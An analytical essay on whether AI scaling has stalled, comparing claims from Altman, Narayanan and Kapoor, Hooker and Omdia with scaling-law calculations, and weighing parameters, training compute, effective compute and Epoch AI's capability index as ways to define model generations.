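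His growth rates depend on which models you compare. GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 2.8 years later. That is only about 4.5x a year, so growth above 10x a year must have happened earlier. Growth below 3x a year fits the most capable models after GPT-4, but the compute used in the largest training runs grew by about 3.9x a year up to Grok 4.

### Altman on giant models

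In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways. Knight (2023) reported the remark for Wired in *OpenAI’s CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over*.

Altman was talking about parameter count. The Decoder's *Large language models* reports that he compared it to the clock speed of computer chips, which manufacturers competed over in the 1990s and 2000s. Clock speed hardly matters to buyers today, although chips are far more powerful. He acknowledged that parameter counts might keep rising. According to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, he reasoned that OpenAI wanted more capable models and would be happy to get them with fewer parameters or by combining several smaller models.

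Some of the press turned this into a much broader claim. Wired's summary of its own article described the research strategy behind ChatGPT as "played out". VentureBeat said the era of unlimited "data, computing and model size" was ending because of rising costs and diminishing returns. It cited the price of Nvidia's chips as evidence of the costs, but gave no measurement of returns. The same article quotes Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, an OpenAI competitor, who thought developers had simply realised that they "may have made models larger than necessary". That is the lesson of Chinchilla, and it is a reason to use compute differently rather than to use less of it.

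Altman also said at the event that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be "for some time" (AIwire, 2023). This statement concerned only OpenAI's next training run.

Altman's prediction about size held for nearly two years, until OpenAI released GPT-4.5. VentureBeat's prediction about compute proved wrong over the same period, because xAI trained Grok 3 with about 22 times GPT-4's compute. According to The Decoder, Altman later told an audience at Stanford that the data clearly supported continued scaling. He has a commercial interest in people believing this, but the statement doesn't contradict what he said about parameters in 2023.

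### Pressure towards smaller models

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful argument in *AI scaling myths*, a June 2024 essay. They pointed out that customers left many of language models' existing abilities unused, largely because of cost. An agent may call a model tens or hundreds of times to complete one task, so a cheaper model can help it more than a more capable one. Building larger models therefore looked to them like a poor business decision, even if those models would have new abilities.

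They used prices as evidence, calling them a rough proxy for size. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Claude 3 Opus at a fifth of the price.

But Narayanan and Kapoor expected training compute to keep rising, because a smaller model needs more training to reach the same performance. Meta had used about 20 times as much compute for Llama 3 8B as for the original LLaMA model of nearly the same size. So they accepted the first claim on the list and rejected the second, at least for now.

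They were also sceptical about future returns. They argued that scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but that no comparable law predicts which new abilities it will gain. They thought developers might have a couple more tenfold increases ahead of them, or might already be done. Like Altman, they brought up clock speeds, but as an example of a trend that ended without warning. Clock speeds had risen for decades, then abruptly stopped rising when manufacturers decided that further increases weren't worthwhile.

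This is a good reason to be uncertain about scaling, but it isn't evidence that returns had already fallen. They argued more specifically that developers were running out of readily available text. They estimated that transcribing all of YouTube would yield much less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used for Llama 3, and they doubted that synthetic data could make up the shortfall. Within a year, Alibaba had trained a model on 36 trillion tokens. A shortage of text may still limit the size of datasets, but it did not do so as early as they suggested it might.

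### The disappointing runs of 2024

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg published reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their next models. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, gives the main details, which came from anonymous employees:

- OpenAI's Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.
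- Google's next Gemini model was improving more slowly than expected, despite more data and compute.
- Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, which performed worse than the company had expected for its size and cost.

These reports are about returns, and they are evidence against the first two claims because they describe companies that were still building larger models and using more compute. Many readers nevertheless concluded that scaling was over. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling", though he also said that it mattered more than ever to scale "the right thing". Narayanan and colleagues wrote a second essay that December, with Benedikt Ströbl, in which they called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

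The reports give no compute figures or scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the models fell short. At least one judgement may also have come too early. Tech Brew (2024), citing Bloomberg, noted that OpenAI had moved Orion into post-training and that the model was not yet ready for release.

More importantly, the scaling laws predict a smaller improvement after GPT-4 than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.009. For GPT-4, using the leaked figures of 277 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, it gives 1.901. This figure is rough because the calculation treats GPT-4 as a dense model. With ten times GPT-4's compute, a model of the best size for that compute would reach 1.872.

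| Step | Increase in training compute | Predicted fall in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | nearly 70x | 0.108 |
| GPT-4 to a model with ten times its compute | 10x | 0.029 |

The second improvement is about a quarter of the first, partly because the increase in compute is smaller. GPT-3 had also trained on very little text for its size, so OpenAI could make a large one-time gain by increasing the ratio of text to parameters.

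Even without these differences, later gains would be smaller. In the formula, a tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that a better model could still avoid, so each tenfold increase has less left to remove. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that the original scaling laws imply that each further gain in quality takes exponentially more compute. Returns to compute have therefore been diminishing all along, and a claim that they are diminishing describes a stall only if they have fallen below what the laws predicted.

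Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in an essay for Fortune (2025) that scaling laws, like Moore's law for computer chips, are "mere observations that might not hold forever". He is right, but showing that a law has stopped holding requires comparing a new model with the trend.

### GPT-4.5 and the Llama 3 trend

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it had called Orion, in February 2025. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow writes that the model disappointed people because OpenAI's launch video showed only small improvements over GPT-4o, and because it did worse than o3-mini, which was 50 times cheaper. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

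But users were comparing GPT-4.5 with models that had benefited from two years of better training methods and, in o3-mini's case, from reasoning. To isolate the effect of pretraining compute, tmychow used the eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so its training methods probably changed little. For each benchmark, tmychow fitted a line relating score to pretraining compute and extended it to GPT-4.5, assuming that the model had used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored on the trend or slightly above it.

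A second version of the test started from GPT-4's scores and added the improvement expected by the time of GPT-4.5. It assumed that training methods became four times as efficient each year, so a tenfold increase in compute over two years amounted to a 160-fold increase in effective compute. The results were very similar to those of the first version.

This is the best public evidence that returns had not collapsed, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the tenfold increase, and the assumed compute is 6.6 times that of the largest Llama model, so the test extends the line well beyond its data. The first version also doesn't account for improvements in methods between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.5. At fourfold progress a year, the seven months between them would be equivalent to about 2.2 times as much compute, so GPT-4.5 should have been somewhat above the line if returns were holding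 up. A reader of the post also argued that post-training has become more effective and may be aimed more directly at benchmarks, so nobody can separate its contribution without access to the underlying pretrained models.

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute from its benchmark scores, however, is only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a quarter of what tmychow assumed and also below Epoch AI's own estimate from chips and training time. If those higher figures are right, GPT-4.5 performed worse for its compute than the models Epoch AI compared it with.

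The two results are closer than they look, because Epoch AI's method can be wrong by a factor of five, and 6.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ differ by a factor of 3.9. GPT-4.5 may have improved about as much as scaling would predict, or somewhat less. Neither comparison supports the claim that extra pretraining compute had stopped helping.

GPT-5 can't settle whether scaling has stalled, because it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. People who found it underwhelming in August 2025 were judging a strategy other than scaling up training compute. Another Fortune article quotes a critic's remark from that February, before GPT-5 existed, that "pure scaling of data and compute didn't even get us to GPT-5". This remark has the same problem, because OpenAI had not then tried a run with 100 times GPT-4's compute and didn't have enough chips for one.

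The fourth claim, that models have stopped improving, has the least support. On 19 December 2024, the programmer Willison (2024) summarised the second essay by Narayanan and his co-authors and mentioned "the lack of a convincing leap forward" since GPT-4. OpenAI announced o3 the next day. In the data Ord used, scores on the AIME maths competition rose from 26 percent for the least-trained version of o1 to 88 percent for o3, mainly because OpenAI used reinforcement learning and longer answers. Maths benchmarks exaggerate how much models have improved at other tasks, but an improvement of that size is hard to reconcile with a general halt.

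### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere's research lab, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Her examples include two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Cohere's Aya 23 8B, which outperform Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B.

These comparisons look alike in parameter count, since each large model has more than 20 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but they differ greatly in training compute.

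| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |

Llama 3 8B used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, so its better results are not evidence against scaling compute. They only show that BLOOM had too many parameters for the compute it used. Falcon 180B is a much better example for Hooker, because it used about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B. Meta must have had better data or better methods to make up for that difference.

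Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, but they don't imply that additional compute is less useful. Llama 3 70B beats Llama 3 8B, and Llama 3.1 405B beats both. The Falcon comparison is therefore evidence that you can't rank models from different developers and years by compute alone, but it provides little evidence about what happens when one developer scales up its current method.

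According to Dubach, Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's pretraining loss, and that results on actual tasks are "murky or inconsistent". Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument, and it is her strongest point. It affects policy as well as forecasting. In an earlier essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker asked whether crossing a particular level of compute really changes how risky a model is, as laws with a fixed FLOP threshold assume.

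### Omdia's 5 percent

The research firm Omdia made the most explicit recent claim about model size, reporting in April 2026 that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* quotes Omdia analyst Alexander Harrowell, who noted that similar slowdowns had accompanied "AI winters" such as the one in the 1980s, when progress and funding dried up. He said this was "clearly not the case today".

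The Standard CIO (2026), a Spanish-language publication, was less careful. It began its report by saying that the era of massive scaling seemed to be reaching its ceiling, though it added that the slowdown in size didn't mean the sector was stagnating.

Omdia hasn't publicly named the 2021 model behind the figure, but it is probably the largest model in Google's *Switch Transformers* (2021), which had 1.6 trillion parameters. In August 2024, Omdia (2024) had said that the biggest models had not grown "since January 2021", the month Google published that paper. *Trillions of Parameters* describes the model as the first published one to exceed a trillion parameters.

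Growth of 5 percent a year from Switch Transformer's 1.6 trillion parameters would also give a plausible size for the largest known models in April 2026, about 2.1 trillion. The same growth from GPT-3's 175 billion would give only 226 billion, far fewer than Llama 3.1 405B had in 2024. Omdia therefore almost certainly started with a model of more than a trillion parameters, most likely Switch Transformer.

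If so, Omdia's trend begins with the total parameters of a very sparse model that needed relatively little compute to train and run. The largest dense model in January 2021 had about a ninth as many parameters. A trend in "parameters" that starts there must look flat for years, even while developers build models that use more and more parameters on each token. A different starting point or way of counting parameters would give a completely different result.

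| Start | End | Change per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch Transformer: 1.6 trillion total | GPT-4: 1.8 trillion total (leaked) | +6% |
| Switch Transformer: 1.6 trillion total | Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion total | +11% |
| GPT-3: 175 billion total | Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion total | +57% |
| GPT-3: 175 billion active | Kimi K3: 104 billion active | −8% |

Moonshot released Kimi K3's parameters three months after Omdia's announcement, and that one model would have roughly doubled the growth rate.

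Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty much earlier. Among 27 models with more than about 70 billion parameters, it found no significant growth in size between 2018 and 2022, although almost nobody thought scaling had stalled in those years. Its researchers suspected that a few early mixture-of-experts models were distorting the trend.

Omdia's own statements aren't quite consistent either. In a later e-book, Harrowell wrote that no larger model had appeared since GPT-4 in 2023, which moves the peak in model size by two years. That makes little difference in parameters, because GPT-4's leaked count is only an eighth larger than Switch Transformer's, but a very large difference in training compute. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest training runs of 2021, took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 took about 25 times that amount, and Grok 4 took nearly 600 times that amount.

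Harrowell attributes much of the slowdown to agents, which improve their results by using tools and so shift some work from expensive GPUs to cheaper ordinary processors. This may help explain why companies have kept their models small recently, but not why the slowdown began in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. Chinchilla's rule, overtraining and limited memory on each server fit the timing better.

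In 2024, Omdia called flat model size a "headwind" for investment in AI infrastructure. It forecast that the market for AI data-centre chips would grow from $78 billion that year to $151 billion in 2029. A later edition of the forecast put the market at $123 billion in 2024 and $207 billion in 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *AIDC chip market to hit $286 billion by 2030*. Sales had therefore passed the level expected for 2029 four years early. Many of those chips run models rather than train them, so the figures don't measure training compute, but they do show that parameter count can be a poor predictor of demand for computing.

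### The limit from fixed model size

There is a much better argument for inferring a stall from model size. In the loss formula, training on more text reduces only the data penalty, B/D^β. However much text a developer uses, a model with N parameters can't reach a loss below

E + A/N^α.

If model size stays flat, additional training must therefore eventually stop helping.

The table shows the corrected formula applied to a dense model with 70 billion parameters. The first row matches Llama 3 70B. The last two columns show what each row's compute would achieve at the best model size.

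| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model | Its loss | Best size for this compute | Loss at that size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 15 trillion | 1.930 | 250 billion | 1.920 |
| 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 150 trillion | 1.912 | 800 billion | 1.885 |
| 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 trillion | 1.905 | 2.6 trillion | 1.862 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.899 | – | – |

The first tenfold increase in compute reduces the 70-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.018, and the second by 0.008. With the best model size for each amount of compute, the reductions would be 0.035 and 0.023. Even with unlimited text, the 70-billion-parameter model could not match a model of the best size trained with about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the limit is about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little above the estimate for Grok 4.

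When a model has the best size for its compute, its size penalty makes up about 51 percent of the loss above E. Unlimited text would remove the other 49 percent. A developer who increased size and data together would achieve the same reduction with about 42 times the compute. If compute grows 5x a year, such a developer would need about 2.3 years to match the lowest loss that additional text could ever give a model kept at its original size.

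The constraint is tighter because real text is finite. Since C ≈ 6ND, compute for a model of fixed size can grow only as fast as the number of training tokens. A run of 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 70 billion parameters would need 1,500 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3 and probably more than the whole of Common Crawl contains. A developer could train on the same text repeatedly, but further repetition eventually improves the model little.

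### Why the limit did not bind from 2023 to 2025

Developers could still gain a good deal by training on more text. Going from Llama 2 70B's 2 trillion tokens to Llama 3 70B's 15 trillion reduces the predicted loss by 0.034, more than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Another 7.5-fold increase would reduce it by about half that amount. Llama 3 70B was closer to the limit for models of its size but had not reached it.

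Most of the leading models also used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, far short of a 42-fold increase. Developers that did increase compute sharply don't seem to have kept their models small. GPT-4.5 was probably much larger than GPT-4, and Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on about the same amount of text as its 70-billion-parameter one. Companies kept their other models small to save money, and could enlarge them again when the savings no longer justified the loss in quality.

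The formula also assumes that a developer's methods and data stay the same. Better training text or a better model design changes the formula's constants and lowers the limit on loss at every size. A mixture-of-experts model can store more in its total parameters while its active parameters stay constant, so a limit calculated from active parameters alone is too high. The formula covers only how well a model predicts text. From late 2024, companies improved their models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, neither of which depends on reaching a lower pretraining loss.

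The argument still holds over the long run. DeepMind fitted the formula to models with at most 16 billion parameters, so the exact limits are unreliable, but any formula of this form implies that some limit exists. If the best models had stayed at GPT-4o's size while pretraining compute kept growing 5x a year, much of that compute would soon have gone to waste. A developer planning much larger pretraining runs therefore has a strong reason to build larger models, and since 2025 newer server racks have made it practical to run them.

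### Trillion-parameter models and the opposite mistake

Parameter counts can also mislead now that models are growing again. TechInsights (2026) reported an estimate of 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, more than five times GPT-4's leaked total. Anthropic has not confirmed the estimate. Even if it is correct, it doesn't imply that Mythos 5 took five times as much training compute as GPT-4, or any other particular amount, because compute depends on how many of the parameters are active and how many tokens the model processed in training.

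| Assumed active parameters | Assumed training tokens | Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 billion (50x sparsity) | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.25 trillion (8x sparsity) | 30 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.25 trillion (8x sparsity) | 150 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

All three rows describe a model with 10 trillion parameters, but training the last takes about 30 times as much compute as training the first. The first would be a smaller run than Llama 3.1 405B's, and the last would be the largest known.

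Moonshot trained its open model Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Only 32 billion of those parameters are active, so training took roughly 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half as much as Llama 3 70B. Kimi K3, also open, is larger than GPT-4 is said to be, but it has 104 billion active parameters, so matching Grok 4's training compute would have taken about 800 trillion tokens. K3's size is not evidence that Moonshot used nearly that many.

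Even between models from the same company, growth in total parameters can overstate or understate growth in compute. From Mistral Large 3 to Mistral Large 4, total parameters grew 56 percent but active parameters only 27 percent. If Mistral AI trained both on the same number of tokens, training compute also rose only 27 percent. From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, total parameters grew 2.8-fold and active parameters 3.3-fold, so the total slightly understates the increase in compute per token.

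## Which quantity best defines a model generation?

People often describe AI progress in generations, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For the early GPT models, the definition of a generation hardly mattered, because each model had many more parameters than the one before, took far more compute to train and did much better on tests. Since 2023, the choice of measure has affected which models count as a new generation. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, and no one outside OpenAI knows whether it has more parameters than GPT-4.

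A good definition of a generation would meet four conditions:

- It puts models in the right order where nobody disputes the order, such as GPT-3 before GPT-4.
- Outsiders can observe the quantity, or at least estimate it closely.
- It predicts what a model can do.
- It keeps the same meaning when developers change their methods.

The main candidates are total parameters, pretraining compute, all training compute, effective compute and measured capability. None of them meets all four conditions.

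### Total parameters

Total parameter count is the worst quantity for defining a generation. It would put GPT-4o, which Erdil estimated at about 200 billion parameters, well behind GPT-4. It also predicts ability poorly across developers. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, Llama 3 8B scores 116.3, higher than the much larger Falcon 180B at 111.7.

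Lohn noted in 2023 that the "large" in "large language model" has no official definition. He suggested a rough minimum of a billion parameters, partly because much bigger models often don't fit on one GPU. He also used Chinchilla's rule to estimate GPT-4's size from the $100 million that OpenAI said it had spent on training. His estimate was 369 billion to 520 billion parameters, but the leaked total is 1.8 trillion.

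Lohn preferred training compute, which reflects the amount of training as well as the model's size. Developers can also fit scaling laws to small models and predict some of the abilities of a much larger one before they build it.

### The hundredfold pattern and Mollick's generations

For several years, OpenAI's version numbers followed training compute closely. According to Forethought, training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Each version therefore used about 70 times the compute of the one before, a little below Epoch AI's round figure of 100 times. GPT-4.5 also fits the pattern if it used ten times GPT-4's compute, because a hundredfold increase per full version implies a tenfold increase per half version.

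GPT-5 did not follow the pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, so OpenAI may have chosen the number partly according to how good the model turned out to be.

The management professor Ethan Mollick proposed smaller steps in *Scaling*, published in One Useful Thing in September 2024. Each model generation, as he defines it, needs about ten times the compute of the one before.

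| Generation | Training compute (FLOP) | Training cost | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gen1 (2022) | under 10²⁵ | $10 million or less | GPT-3.5 |
| Gen2 (2023–2024) | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | $100 million or more | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B |
| Gen3 (expected 2025–2026) | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | $1 billion or more | Grok 3 and GPT-5, both still to come |
| Gen4 | not given | over $10 billion | – |

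Mollick called these labels very rough. He described Gen2 models both by their training compute and as having the capability of GPT-4, and these two descriptions soon conflicted. DeepSeek-V3 is Gen1 by compute, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it scores 133.1 on the ECI, above GPT-4's 126.2.

Mollick ran into the same problem in February 2025, when he first counted both Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Gen3 in One Useful Thing's *A new generation of AIs*. He corrected the article after Anthropic told him that its model had not used 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the higher ECI score, 141.8 to Grok 3's 139.1. OpenAI's o3 also seemed to Mollick to be Gen3, but Epoch AI lists it among models that used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which would make it Gen2.

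Outside estimates of training compute are often too imprecise to settle which generation a model belongs to. Each of Mollick's generations covers a tenfold range, but an Epoch AI estimate labeled "likely" can be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-4 ranges from Gen1 to Gen3.

Compute predicts ability when methods stay the same. Mollick cites an experiment in which translators worked with models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in a model's compute, they finished 12.3 percent faster and earned 16.1 percent more per minute.

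An example from Lohn shows how much methods also matter. Using OpenAI's data on programming problems, he calculated that a $10 million model would write a working program about 64 percent of the time and a $100 million model 74 percent. If the curve continued, a trillion-dollar model would reach just over 91 percent. But developers had already reached 94.4 percent on the same test by adapting GPT-4.

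### Pretraining compute or all training compute

The choice between these two has mattered only since reasoning models appeared. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on GPT-4o, then all four belong to the same generation by pretraining compute, even though GPT-5 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI.

Ranking models by total training compute accounts for reinforcement learning, but it can still put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI gives a simplified example in which GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With newer post-training methods, OpenAI could match its performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training, about a ninth of the original total.

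The total is also harder to define because, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out, the usual figures leave out distillation, synthetic data and the reward models that score answers during training. Including the compute used for these should make the total a better guide to ability, but developers disclose it even less often than pretraining compute.

### Hooker's criticism of compute

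In her 2024 essay on legal compute thresholds, Hooker questions whether raw compute is a useful proxy for risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her central claim that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing." Defining a generation as starting at 10²⁶ FLOP also sets a fixed threshold, so her objection applies there too.

One of her reasons is that longer reasoning improves results without adding training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also mentions distillation, and notes that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of its pretraining compute.

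Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on the essay, suggests thresholds that change over time, other ways to choose which models to examine, and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler write in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that capability and effective compute are better proxies for risk but much harder to measure. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, so regulators can use it to decide which models to examine more closely. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well. It also argues that using them does little harm if a law only requires developers to register their largest systems.

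Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the stronger claim that frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. This has not held up well, since Grok 4 had the largest known training run but didn't clearly beat its competitors.

The more modest replies are convincing, but they only support using compute to choose which models to test. The tests are still needed to find out what the models can do, so these replies don't show that compute is a good definition of a generation.

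### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts for better methods. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the term algorithmic progress for improvements in algorithms, data and training techniques that let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. If these improvements multiply the value of each FLOP by r every year, then a model released t years after some reference model has

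effective compute = C · rᵗ,

where C is its actual training compute. For instance, GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and came out 1.17 years after GPT-4. If r is 3, each FLOP was worth 3.6 times as much by then, so GPT-4o's effective compute is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its actual compute was 1.8 times GPT-4's, but its effective compute was 6.5 times GPT-4's.

Estimates of r vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024), working with Epoch AI, found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about 4x. Later that year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues compared models of similar capability and got rates from 2x to 400x, with a median around 10x. They considered that method quite unreliable.

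Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4 and used about a twentieth of the compute, but its ECI score is close to GPT-4's (124.6 compared with 126.2). That implies compute efficiency improved about 14x a year. But DeepSeek was catching up, so it knew the result was possible and may have been able to train on the output of better models. The leading companies' own methods may improve much more slowly.

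Comparisons with an inefficient model exaggerate progress too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than Grok 3 and took less than a tenth of the compute, but the two models came out a few days apart in the same month, so the gap does not show that training had become ten times as efficient in that time.

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the core learning methods have improved much more slowly. Excluding the Transformer, the design that language models have used since about 2018, he estimates that the efficiency of these methods rose less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30 percent a year. He thinks better data also helped a great deal, though he doesn't know by how much.

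He thinks the 3x estimate is partly an artefact of scale. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a developer who only built bigger Transformers each year would seem to be improving its methods. He also suspects that Amodei's 4x counts some gains twice. When a company adds chips, its utilisation may fall until engineers restore it. If the company counts the engineers' work as better methods and the extra chips as more compute, the same gain appears in both.

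Byrnes wrote the post quickly and says he is not an expert, but he offers a useful check. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes attributes a factor of about six in this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining factor of 100 equals an improvement of 1.9x a year from methods and data together.

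The disagreement about r matters less than you might expect for placing models between generations. The table shows the growth in effective compute at different rates, assuming that GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's compute.

| Yearly progress, r | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (actual compute) | 67x | 1.8x | 10x |
| 1.3x | 140x | 2.5x | 17x |
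| 3x | 1,450x | 6.5x | 86x |
| 10x | 42,000x | 27x | 910x |

A higher rate makes GPT-4.5 look further ahead of GPT-4, but it also makes GPT-4 look further ahead of GPT-3. If the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 counts as one generation, then on a logarithmic scale GPT-4.5 is 0.55 to 0.64 of a generation beyond GPT-4, whichever rate you choose. GPT-4o is 0.14 to 0.31 of a generation beyond GPT-4.

This works only if progress is steady, and reasoning training was a sudden improvement. Epoch AI estimates that it helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that GPT-5 used five times GPT-4's compute. At 3x a year, improvements in other methods multiplied effective compute by 14 in the 2.4 years between the two models. Multiplying 5 by 14 and by 10 gives 700 times GPT-4's effective compute, or about 0.9 of a generation.

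On this measure, OpenAI could reasonably call the model GPT-5 even though its training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. But the result depends on a guess about compute and two uncertain multipliers, none of which outsiders can check.

### Measured capability

The ECI measures results directly, without any estimate of compute. Epoch AI gives each model an ability a, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s. It then looks for the values that make the predicted scores,

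score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d))),

match the real ones as closely as possible. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If s is 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should score 88 percent, and one 40 points above it 98 percent. An easy benchmark therefore says little about the difference between two strong models.

Models can be compared even if they weren't all evaluated on the same benchmarks. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have few benchmarks in common, but models from the years between link the older benchmarks to the newer ones. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

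Outsiders can calculate the index for any model they can test, even if its size and compute are secret. But the index is not very precise. Its 90 percent interval is 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o, so the index can't show that GPT-4o was better.

Results also depend on the choice of tests. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points, two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch AI used only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra scores 61.2 on Artificial Analysis' index, barely above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (60.9), and below Fable 5.1 (65.7).

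Even a single model's score can vary with its reasoning setting. On its own page for Astra, which shows lower scores overall, Artificial Analysis gives the model 57 points at the maximum setting and 43 at the lowest.

Readers can infer almost nothing about a model's inputs from its ECI score. Grok 3 scores 139.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 139.6, but Grok 3 used nearly a hundred times as much training compute. The index's trend therefore doesn't show whether developers are using more compute.

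The index does not divide naturally into generations either, because the best score rises fairly steadily. The only clear break is the faster growth that began when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI introduced Astra as "a new generation of intelligence" on 3 September 2026. Astra scored 166, and Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released up to June, predicted 165.3 for that day.

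### Five OpenAI models compared

The table gives all five measures for OpenAI's main models since 2023. Blank cells mean no usable estimate exists. Effective compute assumes progress of 3x a year and leaves out the gain from reasoning.

| Model | Total parameters | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | All training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute (GPT-4 = 1) | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
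| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (leaked) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about the same | 1 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion (Erdil) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about the same | 6.5 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5–7 trillion (informal guess) | 1.2–5.6 × 10²⁶ | about the same | 50–230 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3–2.0 trillion (from rare facts) | | probably less than GPT-4.5 | | 150.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | | | 166 |

The measures conflict most for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 is probably ahead in both parameters and training compute, but GPT-5 scores 12 points higher on the ECI. Someone who defines generations by inputs would call GPT-4.5 the bigger advance and might not count GPT-5 as a new generation. By capability, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

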